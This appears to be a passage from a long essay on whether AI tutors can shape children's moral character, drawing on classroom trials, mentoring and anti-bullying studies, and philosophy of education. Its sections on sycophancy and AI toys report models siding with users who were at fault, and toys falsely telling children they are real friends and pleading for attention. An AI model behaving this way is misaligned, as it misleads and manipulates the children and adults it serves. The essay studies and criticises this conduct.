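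Lara and Deckers want to keep the assistant free of any built-in moral position. This is hard because someone has to decide which questions to ask. "How would your teacher feel?" and "Was the homework fair?" are both neutral in form, but they lead a child in opposite directions. A nine-year-old probably won't notice this and object, though an adult may.

They also expect people to trust a reliable machine more than a human adviser, and so to find its arguments more persuasive. They count this as an advantage, but it is also the main danger. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) asked adults whether to sacrifice one life to save five, after showing them advice with or without an argument. The advice influenced them either way, much as it did in the laptop experiments by Landes and colleagues. A trusted questioner could likewise lead a child to an answer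 without improving her reasoning.

Lara and Deckers acknowledge that their assistant would not directly overcome weak will or strong emotion. They hope that good arguments will indirectly change people's motives, and that virtual reality could make the effects of their actions more vivid. The sticker experiment, in which young children broke a rule they accepted, gives little support to the hope that arguments will change motives.

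### A conversation about copied homework

Good questioning is hard. Suppose the girl tells her AI tutor that copying was fine because her friend said yes and nobody got hurt. A good questioner would start from her reason and ask what she thinks her teacher will do after marking the homework. This draws her attention to someone she has left out, but lets her work out the consequence herself. A model that lectures would instead send three paragraphs on honesty and the value of effort. She might agree with it all and learn only what to say next time.

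She replies that her teacher will think she understands fractions, but that it serves the teacher right for setting so much work. She is now claiming both that she has too much homework and that this justifies copying. A good questioner would take the complaint seriously, then ask whether too much homework makes copying all right or whether there is another way to deal with it. A model could easily concede too soon by answering that she did have a lot to do and that everyone needs a break. That would be kind, but it would leave the second claim untested. Models' general tendency to agree with their users makes this mistake more likely.

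Next, the tutor asks whether it would be all right for a classmate to copy her work without asking. She says no, because that would be stealing, whereas her own friend had agreed. The tutor should tell her that this is a good distinction, and could then ask whether her friend can give permission on the teacher's behalf. A steering model would ignore the distinction and ask, "So can you see now why lying to your teacher is wrong?" This lectures her, because she can tell which answer is expected.

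Finally, she says that maybe she should own up, but then her friend would be in trouble too. Honesty now conflicts with loyalty, and there may be no answer that satisfies both. The tutor could ask what she can truthfully say about her own part and whether she wants to talk to her friend first. It should not promise that the teacher will be pleased, because the teacher may not be.

If she asks the tutor whether copying was wrong, strict neutrality would be a poor response. She has already given her own view, and refusing to answer could suggest that all answers are equally good. The tutor could say it thinks copying misled her teacher, explain why in a sentence, and ask whether she sees a problem with that reason. The Indian facilitators did not hide their position either.

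A chatbot can also ask too many questions. *Exploring the Potential of Generative AI to Support the Development of Reasoning* (Nakamura, 2026) studied the conversations of 20 Japanese sixth-graders who used a chatbot to explain how levers work. Its questions helped some pupils organise their ideas, but when it kept asking, pupils sometimes shifted from explaining levers to answering the AI. Others could complete their explanation by following an example sentence. In a moral discussion, a child in either position might give good reasons that meant nothing to her.

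### Trials with school pupils

Japanese teachers have been early to try AI in moral lessons, helped by a national curriculum that asks pupils to consider moral questions from several sides. In 吉田 (2026), *役割演技と生成AI対話を組み合わせた道徳授業の実践*, a teacher named Yoshida describes one lesson with a class of four sixth-graders. They read about three men who hear a rumour that their old friend Lorenzo has run off with his company's money. The first would give him money and let him escape. The second would urge him to surrender but let him go if he refused, and the third would report him to the police if he refused. The pupils acted out the men's argument, and then one of them talked with ChatGPT, which played Lorenzo. Yoshida relayed the messages between them, having told ChatGPT to ask questions instead of giving answers.

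The child was torn between the second and third men, wanting to believe Lorenzo but also thinking that "wrong is wrong". The chatbot warmly thanked the child for wanting to believe him and asked what would happen to Lorenzo. The child wanted Lorenzo to admit his guilt because it would bring relief. The chatbot asked whether the relief would be the child's or Lorenzo's. Afterwards the child sided with the man who would let Lorenzo go, and wrote that urging Lorenzo to surrender had been about the child's own peace of mind.

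Yoshida sees this as deeper reflection, and the question about relief was a good one. But the chatbot was playing Lorenzo, who stood to gain from leniency. It thanked the child for being loyal, asked whether they would still be friends, and never mentioned the people whose money was missing. It stated no position, but it asked every question from Lorenzo's point of view. The lesson therefore shows that a chatbot restricted to questions can still steer a child. It is unclear whether the child's judgement improved, because wanting a friend to face up to a theft is a respectable view and not merely a selfish one.

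A study in Mumbai involved more pupils but also reported no test of their judgement. Lakshmi, Thakare and colleagues (*Unpacking student engagement with everyday ethics in GenAI mediated dialogue*, 2025) followed 23 children aged 10 and 11 who had each written a personal code of ethics during a 20-hour course. Each child then talked for about an hour with a chatbot built to answer according to that code. Of the children's 431 messages, 173 (40%) were greetings, procedural remarks or gibberish. In the next largest group, 96 messages, the children took a personal moral position, such as promising to keep a friend's secrets.

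Lakshmi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot encouraged children to engage with values, but an hour of talking about values is not evidence that the children's values changed. Some of the messages may not have been the children's own. The researchers attribute one message to a pupil, but it sets out a dilemma about looking after a younger sibling and ends with a question, which sounds more like the chatbot. The design also has the weakness that Lara and Deckers identified. A chatbot limited to the child's stated values has no basis for questioning them, while Blatt's method depends on someone who disagrees.

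Ezoe, Goto and Takagi (2026), in *The Effects of AI-Generated Opinions on Promoting Multi-Faceted and Multi-Perspective Thinking*, showed AI-written opinions to Japanese fifth-graders discussing "The Magician", a well-known story about a poor performer who must choose between performing at a big theatre and keeping a promise to a lonely boy. They compared the wording of pupils' answers, gave the pupils a questionnaire, and concluded that the pupils welcomed the opinions and considered the story from more perspectives. Two of the three researchers work for an educational software company. More varied wording is also a weak measure of judgement, because a child can repeat a new point of view without weighing it.

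*Constructive Controversy with AI* describes American fourth- and fifth-graders who debated environmental topics with ChatGPT. The researchers were impressed by the pupils' ethical reasoning, but they relied on transcripts, interviews, observations and writing. Shin, De Gagne and colleagues used a stronger design in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Learning on Nursing Students' Ethical Decision-making*, randomly assigning 99 students in Korea to learn with ChatGPT or to a comparison group. However, the participants were nursing students, so the study is a poor guide to children.

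These school studies are much weaker than the research on ordinary classroom discussion. Yoshida's pupils had one lesson and the Mumbai chats lasted an hour, while dilemma discussion worked best over 3 to 12 weeks. Neither study had a comparison group, so any change could have come from the rest of the lesson. In Yoshida's class, two of the four pupils changed their answer after the role play and two after talking with the AI. One pupil changed both times, returning to their original answer.

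A convincing trial would compare pupils who discuss dilemmas with an AI, pupils who discuss the same dilemmas with classmates, and pupils who do neither. It would need to run for at least a term and test the pupils on dilemmas they had not seen. Some pupils should also get a chance to cheat or own up, because the dilemma tests would measure only judgement, not behaviour.

### When no classmates disagree

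Blatt's method relies heavily on disagreement between pupils, and a child alone with a chatbot has no classmates to disagree with. Classmates can also notice things that the chatbot misses. During the role play in Yoshida's lesson, one pupil objected that they didn't know whether Lorenzo had really taken the money. This was the most important question in the story, because Lorenzo turns out to be innocent. The chatbot never raised it, and let the child go on assuming that he was guilty.

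A classmate also has a life outside the conversation. If the girl's friend says she felt used when she handed over her homework, the girl has to deal with someone she will see tomorrow. She can't close the window or rephrase her question until she gets a more agreeable reply, as she could with a chatbot. A chatbot could suggest that the friend felt used, but only as a guess.

Group discussion can also change what children think their classmates will accept. Dhar and colleagues suggest that a boy may believe he should help with housework but hold back because others would mock him. If the whole class has discussed it, he may have less to fear. A tutor that persuaded him in private would not change the other boys' opinions. Similarly, a girl who decides to stop copying may find it hard in a class where everyone shares answers.

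Developers have tried using AI to stand in for the missing participants. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one AI leads an ethics discussion and others join as group members. This could expose a child to more arguments than a single chatbot would. But all the characters ran on the same model, GPT-4o, so they could share its blind spots, and the child would have no real friendships at stake in the discussion.

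A simpler option is to have the class debate the AI's answer. Aomori Prefecture, in northern Japan, suggests that teachers read out an AI-written opinion and ask whether pupils agree, whether there are exceptions, and how it compares with their own lives. MEXT's *こんなときどうする？*, a case report from Japan's education ministry, describes third-graders in Sapporo doing something similar in a lesson about keeping promises. After comparing the AI's suggestions with their own, they began to doubt that the AI was much use, until one child said it could still give them hints. The AI adds an opinion to the discussion, but the children still have to respond to one another.

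## What practice, feedback and relationships add

A girl who has talked through copying her homework and decided to own up still has to do it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that people become honest through acts like this. He compared virtue to a craft, saying that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre. Philosophers call this habituation.

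Aristotle observed that people who keep playing the lyre badly become bad players, so learners need someone to correct them as they practise. He also thought that an honest person doesn't just tell the truth automatically, but notices when honesty matters and is glad to have been honest, even when it puts her at a disadvantage. A child may begin by telling the truth because her parents insist on it, and only later come to value it for its own sake. Aristotle expects the behaviour to come first, whereas lessons usually try to change what a child thinks or cares about in the hope that her behaviour will follow.

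If he is right, programmes that change how children deal with other people every day should have more effect than lessons about values. But the cheating tests of the 1920s suggest that habits may stay tied to the situations in which children practised them. The best evidence would show children behaving better towards people outside the programme, and still doing so after it ended.

### A year with a mentor

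*The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2018) tested a German programme called Balu und Du ("Baloo and You"), which pairs a primary school child with a volunteer mentor, usually a university student, for up to a year. A pair typically spends one afternoon a week cooking, visiting a zoo, making things or just talking, and there is no course on values. The researchers recruited 590 families in Bonn and Cologne that had a low income, less-educated parents or a single parent, and offered a mentor to 212 chosen at random. The children were about eight. Those who got a mentor had 23 meetings on average, or about 92 hours, more than twice as long as a year of Positive Action lessons.

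The researchers measured prosociality, a general readiness to trust and help others, in three ways. Children divided tokens, which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and children they would never meet. The children also said how much they trusted other people, and their mothers rated how often they shared, helped and showed consideration. The interviewers did not know which children had been offered mentors, and the mentors did not know what the researchers would measure.

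Soon after the year ended, children who had been offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. Two years later the difference was still 0.22. These figures include the quarter of the children offered a mentor for whom the organisers never found one. For those who had a mentor, Kosse and colleagues estimate an initial effect of about 0.40. Around 30% of the families had left the study by the last interview, but dropout was unrelated to the offer of a mentor or to the children's starting scores.

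The effect was clearest in the token games and borderline for trust. Mothers' ratings of everyday behaviour did not improve significantly (p = 0.27). Kosse and colleagues note that parents' reports tend to be less accurate than choices with real prizes. But these mothers knew about the mentor, which should, if anything, have made their ratings more favourable. Adults' ratings also did better than a short task in the French study of self-control. The trial is therefore better evidence that mentored children are more generous to strangers in a game than that they are kinder at home.

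Kosse and colleagues attribute roughly 40% of the effect to contact with a more prosocial adult and another 20% to more time spent on shared activities such as conversation and games. These shares are uncertain because the researchers did not randomly give some children kinder mentors than others. The mentors were far more prosocial than the mothers but about equally patient and willing to take risks, and the children changed only in prosociality, which supports the idea that the children were copying their mentors. The effect was also largest for children whose mothers scored low on prosociality.

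Other mentoring programmes have a more mixed record. A relationship with an adult can evidently change a child, but the change is not always lasting or good. In a German trial with disadvantaged adolescents, Woessmann and co-authors found that mentoring raised an index combining school performance, patience and social skills, and plans for work by half a standard deviation after one year. After three years, the effects on grades and work plans remained, but those on patience and social skills had disappeared. An American counselling programme for boys harmed participants, according to Joan McCord's thirty-year follow-up, published in 1978.

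### Practice in seeing another side

In *Building Social Cohesion in Ethnically Mixed Schools*, Alan, Baysan and colleagues studied over 6,500 pupils aged 8 to 12 in 80 Turkish schools that had taken in many Syrian refugees. From November 2018 to May 2019, teachers in 40 randomly chosen schools taught three lessons a week on perspective-taking, the ability to work out what other people think, feel and want. Pupils watched a cartoon in which children excluded someone, then filled in thought bubbles for the characters. They also guessed what their classmates were feeling, and read the diaries of a newcomer and a child who meets one. The other schools spent the same hours on subjects such as hygiene and art, so pupils in both groups had equal time with their classmates.

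The researchers asked an administrator at each school to log serious violent incidents for ten school days. In the comparison schools, pupils from the study classes started 1.88 incidents on average. In the programme schools, they started 1.21 fewer, or 64% fewer. The programme schools also had half as many incidents in which someone hurt a pupil from these classes.

The children also became more trusting and generous in games with real prizes. In one game, each child got four tokens and could send some to a partner. The researchers tripled whatever the child sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Pupils in the programme sent 0.27 more tokens to an anonymous classmate and 0.21 more to a child at another school. They were also 7 percentage points more likely to donate tokens to a stranger. The strangers had no part in the programme, so this is some evidence of transfer.

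However, pupils in the programme did not report less bullying, and their teachers did not give them better marks for conduct. Alan and colleagues suggest that serious fights may have become less common while pupils and teachers became more alert to minor unkindness. Teachers who had trained in the programme may also have settled more fights themselves, so administrators heard about fewer of them. The large fall in violence is based on ten days of records, and the researchers took all their measurements at the end of the programme year. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Teaching Students Perspective-taking to Mitigate Social Exclusion of Refugee Children in Turkey* describes a follow-up in middle school, where pupils have new classmates, as still under way.

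This result complicates Aristotle's prediction, because the programme was a course of lessons. But the pupils spent much of it practising a skill with the same children they played and fought with at break. If a girl misread a classmate's feelings, he could tell her so.

### Making bullying less rewarding

The Finnish anti-bullying programme KiVa works more directly on how children behave in the playground. Its designers believe that children often bully to gain status and will do it less if onlookers stop encouraging them and support the victim. Pupils have the equivalent of twenty 45-minute lessons a year, with discussion and role play, and a small team of staff handles each confirmed case. According to *The Effectiveness of the KiVa Bullying Prevention Program in Wales, UK* (Axford, Bjornstad and colleagues, 2020), the team can ask the child who bullied to commit to helping the victim,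 and it meets both children again two weeks later. This is close to what Aristotle had in mind, since an adult asks the child to do particular things for a particular person and then checks whether the child did them.

*The effects and costs of an anti-bullying program (KiVa)* (Bowes, Babu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 118 British primary schools with 11,111 pupils. After one school year, 17.7% of pupils in the KiVa schools reported being bullied at least two or three times a month, compared with 20.7% in the comparison schools. The rate in the KiVa schools was already 1.3 points lower at the start. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that the odds of being bullied were 13% lower with KiVa, which means the share of pupils bullied was about two percentage points lower.

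Pupils in the KiVa schools also reported slightly more empathy for victims. But they were as likely as other pupils to say that they bullied someone, their teachers saw no improvement in kind or helpful behaviour, and they felt less able to defend a victim. Bowes and colleagues want to see that last result repeated before anyone relies on it. In the earlier Welsh trial, Axford and colleagues found no significant effect on being bullied or on bullying others. That trial had only 21 schools, so it could reliably detect an effect only if the programme halved the number of victims. Trials in Finland, the Netherlands and Italy found larger effects than the British one.

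Fewer children were bullied, but no fewer admitted to bullying, perhaps because bullies don't admit to it. KiVa may also have changed the onlookers more than the bullies. The bullies may be no kinder, and behave better only because nobody laughs any more. Aristotle could reply that people often start behaving decently for reasons like this and later do so out of habit. The British trial could not test that, because it ended while the pupils were still in the same classes.

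### Which ingredients matter

J-PAL, a research network based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has reviewed 33 randomised evaluations of programmes that teach social and emotional skills. The review, *Teaching Socioemotional Skills for a Safe and Supportive School Environment*, concludes that these programmes work best when they also change what pupils expect of one another and involve influential pupils, and when teachers and parents behave as the programme recommends. It describes results study by study and gives no average effect. Its academic lead, Sule Alan, also led the Turkish trial and several of the other studies.

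Some of the most striking results came from giving pupils an active role. In an American study, well-connected pupils aged roughly 10 to 14 campaigned publicly against conflict at their schools, and disciplinary incidents fell by 25% within a year. In another Turkish trial, older middle school pupils taught a course to younger ones. Among the older pupils, 2.1% were involved in serious disciplinary incidents, compared with 5.6% without the programme. J-PAL suggests that repeating the course's messages to younger children made the older pupils feel accountable for their social environment.

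Contact with other children can also do harm. An after-school programme in Ireland made pupils' behaviour worse, partly because they picked up bad habits from each other in the group sessions. Parents, who were meant to take part too, attended an average of 2.3 of nine sessions.

Few of the studies followed pupils for long. In Turkey, lessons in patience still affected children's choices up to three years later. In Switzerland, pupils who had practised self-control and problem-solving were, 17 years later, more likely to have gone to university, although the programme had not made them less aggressive. This lasting benefit is closer to the performance side of character than to honesty or kindness.

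The evidence fits Aristotle's prediction fairly well. Mentoring and perspective-taking changed how children treated strangers in games, and KiVa slightly reduced the number of victims, while the seven American schoolwide programmes had no overall effect. But the trials used different measures in different countries, and some of the American programmes included service projects as well as lessons. A direct test would randomly assign some children to lessons on kindness and others to regular responsibility for a younger pupil, then observe how both groups behave elsewhere.

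### What an AI system can supply

No published trial seems to have tested whether coaching by an AI system improves children's everyday conduct, but the programmes run by people show what such coaching would have to provide.

| Ingredient | What an AI system could do | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with other people | Suggest something to do, or rehearse it in role play | The other person, whose reaction matters to the child |
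| Feedback | Respond within seconds, as often as she likes | Knowledge of what she really did |
| Follow-up | Ask a week later how it went, if it keeps a record | Any consequence if she invents an answer or closes the app |
| A kind adult | Be patient and friendly | A person who has given up an afternoon for her |
| Classmates' expectations | Help a class to plan a campaign or a project | Any effect on classmates if it talks only to her |

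Rehearsal is probably the most promising of these. The girl who copied her homework could practise admitting it to her teacher, with the AI playing the teacher, and try again if her first attempt turned into an excuse. But the tutor would not see whether she told her real teacher the next day. If she falsely reported that the conversation had gone well, the tutor might praise her, and she would learn that claiming to be honest is enough.

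An AI tutor can see whether a child tries a problem before asking for help, and whether she admits that she does not understand. It could let her mark some of her own answers and tell her when her marks were too generous. This would give her practice in honesty with immediate feedback, though the habit might not carry over to other settings.

The child also owes the tutor nothing. If she promises a friend that she will stop copying and then breaks her word, the friend may be hurt or stop trusting her. A tutor has no such stake in her promise and may not remember it. Mentors also give up their time. According to Kosse and colleagues, children learn that they are valued when someone regularly spends time with them. A child who talked to a companion for 20 minutes a day would spend about as many hours with it in a school year as these children spent with their mentors. But the companion is equally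 available to everyone, so its attention doesn't show that she in particular matters.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

If practice forms character, a system that makes bad conduct easier could do harm without recommending a bad value. The best-studied way this might happen is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other users had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

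In the first of two experiments on how this affects people, 804 participants read about a conflict and an AI's reply, then answered as if they were the person in the wrong. Those who read a reply that took that person's side were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right than those who read a critical reply. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given the sycophantic version were more certain that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. In both experiments, people trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it again.

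In these experiments, Cheng and colleagues asked people what they were willing to do but did not check whether anyone apologised. In the first experiment, the other chatbot sided with the forum users who had judged the person to be wrong. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not lead participants to blame the other person more or to consider that person's view less. Blaming someone and considering their view are not the same as being willing to apologise, but the finding is a reason to be cautious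 about the earlier result.

In a longer experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal matters with a chatbot every other day or not using one. Those given a sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social contact than those given a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they did not spend less time with other people. The researchers think the sycophantic chatbot made people feel so well understood that friends and family seemed worse by comparison. When another 500 people tried three styles of chatbot, 55% preferred the sycophantic one.

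None of these were studies of children, and neither team reports separate results for minors. Children might be more affected than adults because they have had less practice at apologising and are less sure what friends owe each other. But they also have parents and teachers who tell them to apologise, which few adults have. The review *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (October 2026) discusses concerns about how young people will learn to disagree and make up if their AI companions always agree with them. It also raises the possibility that autistic adolescents will come to expect people to be as endlessly patient as those companions. These worries are reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that either happens.

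Suppose the girl's friend is angry because the teacher caught them both. A chatbot could tell the girl she had been under pressure and her friend was overreacting. If that persuaded her not to apologise, she would lose a chance to practise. Over a childhood, many lost chances could add up to a real difference in character, but the longest of these experiments lasted three weeks.

Making chatbots less sycophantic may also make them seem less empathetic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating how far a chatbot flatters its user. When researchers tested it with 877 people, those who saw a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to see it as more empathetic. A developer who trains a tutor to stop flattering children therefore has to take care that it doesn't become cold.

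### Toys that call themselves friends

When a five-year-old said "I love you" to Gabbo, a soft toy that talks using a language model, the toy answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." The exchange comes from a study described in the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. The researchers filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent. They also surveyed and consulted people who work with young children.

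The toy often failed at ordinary parts of friendship. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested carrying on with the fun. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it could not open the present and changed the subject. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, fears that children will take their feelings to such a toy instead of an adult, and get no comfort from either.

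Some children hugged and kissed Gabbo, and said they loved it. Goodacre acknowledges that this may have been imaginative play. Children also hug teddy bears, and the study did not compare Gabbo with one. The study is good evidence that this toy handled feelings badly, but with 14 children and no follow-up, it could not show whether playing with Gabbo changed how the children treated people.

The three toys that Common Sense Media tested had the opposite fault of being too affectionate. Its staff used accounts set to ages 6 to 13, and no children took part. When a tester worried about using Bondu too much, the toy said, "I'm real as your friend". When another asked Miko 3 whether it liked their talks as much as the tester did, it replied, "Not as much as I like you." Miko 3 also agreed to talk all night. When a tester stopped answering Bondu, it sent several messages to win them back. Common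 Sense Media warns that children who get used to such agreeable company may find real friends disappointing, and advises against AI toys for children aged five and under.

The test measured what the toys say, and the warning about real friends is a prediction. But a toy that tells a six-year-old it is a real friend and likes her more than she likes it is telling her something false to keep her attention. Parents who want their child to value honesty can reasonably object to that, whatever long-term studies find about its effect on her.

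The mentoring trial makes attachment harder to judge. Kosse and colleagues think that much of the benefit came from children growing close to a kind adult. If so, an AI companion could probably shape a child's character this way only if she became attached to it, which is what critics want to prevent. Attachment would also make the companion's other behavior more influential, including flattering her or begging her to stay. To keep the benefit without that danger, a designer could have the AI direct her towards people, for example by suggesting that she tell her grandmother about her day.

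### Manners and the word "I"

Parents have also worried that children who order a voice assistant around will become rude to people. In 2018, Amazon gave its assistant Alexa a feature that thanks children for saying "please". Little research has tested whether the way children speak to assistants affects how they treat people. In 2021, Alexis Hiniker and colleagues at the University of Washington published an experiment with 22 children aged 5 to 10. An animated character on a tablet taught them to say a nonsense word, "bungo", whenever it spoke too slowly. Most later tried the word on a parent who spoke slowly, often as a joke, but few used it with a researcher they had just met.

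The children could therefore carry a habit over from a machine to a person, but they did so selectively. The experiment did not test rudeness, and a silly word used in fun is poor evidence of what years of giving orders to a voice assistant would do. A better test would give voice assistants to some families at random and record how the children speak to people months later. Until someone runs that test, the effect on manners remains a plausible worry.

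England has a rule against educational chatbots calling themselves "I", partly to discourage unhealthy attachments. *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?* (Hills and Henkel, 2026) questions whether the rule will help. Henkel helped build an AI mathematics tutor, so he has a stake in the answer. In one experiment they describe, a chatbot seemed no more human or trustworthy when it said "I" than when it said "the system", though giving it a voice did make it seem more human. In a second study, people who used a chatbot with an expressive voice did not end up with worse wellbeing than those who used text. How much people used it and how they saw it mattered more. But people largely chose how much to use it, so heavy use could be a result of unhappiness as well as a cause.

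Both studies were of adults, and a four-year-old may respond differently to "I". If the results apply to children, the rule targets the wrong feature, since a talking toy would seem human however it referred to itself. Hills and Henkel say the team behind Henkel's tutor concentrated instead on keeping conversations on mathematics and passing worrying messages to an adult. The rule could also make it harder for a tutor to set an example of honesty. A tutor that made a mistake could not say "I got that wrong" and would have to say that the answer was wrong, as people often do when they want to avoid blame.

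## Which values AI tutors should cultivate, and who should decide

Experiments may show whether an AI tutor can shape a child's character, but not which values it should try to teach. Companies already have to decide how a tutor replies when a child says she copied her homework, even though there is no agreed answer. Philosophers of education have long argued about what a teacher should do in such cases, mainly about how well justified a value must be before a teacher may promote it, and whether teachers, parents or the child should have the final say.

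### Why full neutrality is impossible

A company might try to avoid choosing which values to teach by instructing its tutor never to comment on right and wrong. If a girl tells the tutor that she copied a friend's answers and it replies, "Let's look at question four," she may conclude that copying doesn't matter. A textbook wouldn't comment on copying either, but the tutor is responding to her confession. If she then asks it to reword her friend's answers to sound like her own, it can't stay neutral, because it must either help her deceive her teacher or refuse.

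An AI tutor's design expresses values before any child raises a moral question. Khanmigo's does so by refusing to give answers. Similarly, defenders of character education point out that pupils pick up virtues and vices from the people around them at school, whether or not anyone planned it.

A tutor can still be neutral on a particular question, for example by explaining the case for two political parties without recommending either. But the philosopher Michael Hand argues in *Moral education in the community of inquiry* that treating every moral question this way misleads pupils, because it presents well-justified standards as matters of reasonable disagreement. Someone therefore has to decide which questions a tutor should treat as open.

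### What a tutor owes the child

Some values govern an AI tutor's own conduct, while others are values it tries to develop in the child. In its conduct, a tutor should tell the child the truth, including that it is a machine and that adults may read the conversation, and it should not flatter the child or plead with them to stay. Trying to give the child a settled habit of honesty is a separate aim. A doctor, for example, must tell patients the truth, but it isn't her job to make them more truthful. Developers' published specifications deal mostly with conduct.

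An AI tutor needs much less justification for behaving well than for trying to form a child's character. Children are owed honest treatment whatever they grow up to believe, so a tutor can be honest with Catholic, Muslim and atheist children without taking sides between their families. The tutor's conduct is also easier to check. Anyone with the transcripts can look for lies, but finding out whether the tutor made a child honest would mean following that child for years.

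Honesty can still conflict with what parents want. Suppose a six-year-old asks her tutor whether Father Christmas is real, and her parents have told the tutor to say yes. It would have to lie to follow their instruction, but saying no would overrule them on a harmless family custom. The tutor could say that this is a good question for her mum and dad, although a sharp child may guess the answer from that. Parents can reasonably decide which questions a tutor should leave to them, but neither they nor companies or governments are entitled to have it deceive the child.

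### Virtues that most traditions share

People almost everywhere admire honesty, fairness, courage and kindness. Parents who disagree about religion or politics usually want their children to have all four, and it is hard to imagine a society without them. Defenders of character education conclude that schools can cultivate such virtues without favouring one tradition. Kristján Kristjánsson, a philosopher at the Jubilee Centre, is among the best known of these defenders. *Reconsidering the 'Ten Myths' about Character Education* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues, returns to ten common objections that he had earlier dismissed as myths, such as the claim that virtue is an essentially religious, conservative or paternalistic idea. In their Aristotelian view, virtues are part of what makes a human life go well, so a tutor that helped a girl become honest would benefit her, not just make her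 easier to manage.

People who agree on the name of a virtue can still disagree about what it requires. In one family, a respectful child politely says what she thinks, while in another she never contradicts her grandfather. Defenders of character education compare this to driving, where skill is recognisable whether a country drives on the left or the right. The comparison is fair, but a driver still has to know which side of the road to use. Similarly, if a child tells a tutor that she thinks her grandfather is wrong, the tutor has to encourage her either to speak up or to keep quiet.

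Virtues can also conflict, as honesty and loyalty do when owning up would get a friend into trouble. Aristotelians rely here on practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation. Chatbots give moral advice whenever people ask for it, and adults often follow it, so a child still needs enough judgement of her own to tell when the advice is bad. The Jubilee Centre's *The AI Era Could Be Character Education's Defining Moment* also argues that people will need more practical wisdom, but the reason it gives, that "AI does not tell us what we ought to do", is wrong about chatbots.

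Critics also doubt that good principles produce good lessons. *Lessons in character education* examines the Jubilee Centre's own teaching resources and finds that they justify many of the complaints Kristjánsson called myths, including that character education is individualistic and anti-intellectual. A defender can answer that the centre could improve its materials without giving up its aims, but the materials are what children are taught with. An AI tutor could likewise nag children even if the company selling it had published an admirable list of virtues.

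These virtues are safe to teach because people widely agree on them, but most children already accept them, which limits what a tutor could add. A tutor would probably have more influence on subjects where a child has no opinion yet, and adults often disagree about those.

### Standards with a decisive justification

Hand thinks teachers should judge a standard by the strength of the argument for it, not by how many traditions accept it. He thinks there are decisive reasons not to cheat and to keep promises, so teachers should try to persuade pupils to accept these standards. He considers the arguments about eating meat and a duty to vote inconclusive, so teachers should explain both sides and let pupils form their own views. He also thinks there are decisive reasons to reject some standards, such as bans on masturbation and homosexual acts, and that teachers should help pupils see where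 the arguments for such standards fail.

Teachers can persuade pupils without lecturing them. Hand compares this to a mathematics teacher who knows the answer and guides pupils towards it without giving it away. He rules out indoctrination, which he defines as getting people to hold beliefs on some basis other than evidence and argument. Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, adds that indoctrination depends on the result, not the teacher's intention. He objects to it because beliefs that never rested on evidence are hard to correct with evidence. By his definition, an AI companion could indoctrinate a child who believed it only because she was fond of it, even if its makers didn't intend this.

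He justifies the basic standards as a response to what the philosopher David Copp calls the problem of sociality. People are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, care more about themselves and their families than about strangers, and compete for limited resources. So conflict is always likely, and sympathy and self-interest are not enough to prevent it. Everyone is safer and better off if people commit to standards against killing, stealing, lying and cheating, and expect others to keep them too.

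A clever child might reply that one copied worksheet won't bring down society. John White, another philosopher of education, raised this objection using the example of a pupil who steals sweets. Hand answers that his argument gives the pupil a reason to become someone who doesn't steal, rather than a separate reason to resist each temptation. He adds that it is hard to keep up a pretence of being such a person among friends and family, that the pretence works only if most people don't try it, and that people care at least a little about those they harm. This last point is probably the most useful for a tutor, because a child can understand it by thinking about her teacher.

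Hand's theory is contractarian, meaning that it justifies moral rules by the benefits people gain when everyone follows them. In *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education*, Clayton and Stevens object that under this justification, powerful people would owe nothing to those too weak to help or harm them. Hand replies that few people are weak in every way or forever, and that most of us feel some sympathy for those who are. Clayton and Stevens answer that schools routinely teach that we should leave a habitable planet for people who will live centuries from now, even though those people can neither help nor harm us and few of us feel much sympathy for them.

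They also see a conflict between Hand's theory and his opposition to indoctrination. If the point of moral rules is to keep the peace, a ruler might keep it better by training people to obey without thinking. Thomas Hobbes, one of the founders of the contractarian tradition, wanted the sovereign to decide which doctrines people could teach. A government that controlled a national AI tutor could use the same argument. Hand objects that beliefs instilled this way are hard to correct. This is a good objection, but it depends on valuing truth and independent thought for reasons that his theory of morality does not supply.

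Clayton and Stevens prefer an approach based on the work of John Rawls, who looked for political principles that free and equal citizens could accept despite their different religions and philosophies. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of society, but a tutor could take a similar approach. It could explain that copying is unfair to classmates who did the work, without relying on God's commands or a theory of why morality exists.

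The choice of theory matters little for homework, since nearly every moral theory condemns deceiving a teacher to get a better mark. Sorting the other standards into settled and controversial ones is harder. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) accepts that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrinating pupils, but warns that they will sometimes mistake a controversial standard for a settled one. Sprod (2020) doubts that the lines between Hand's groups are as sharp as Hand suggests. Hand could sensibly advise teachers who are unsure to treat a question as open, but this would only help those who realise that they might be wrong.

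### Keeping the child's future open

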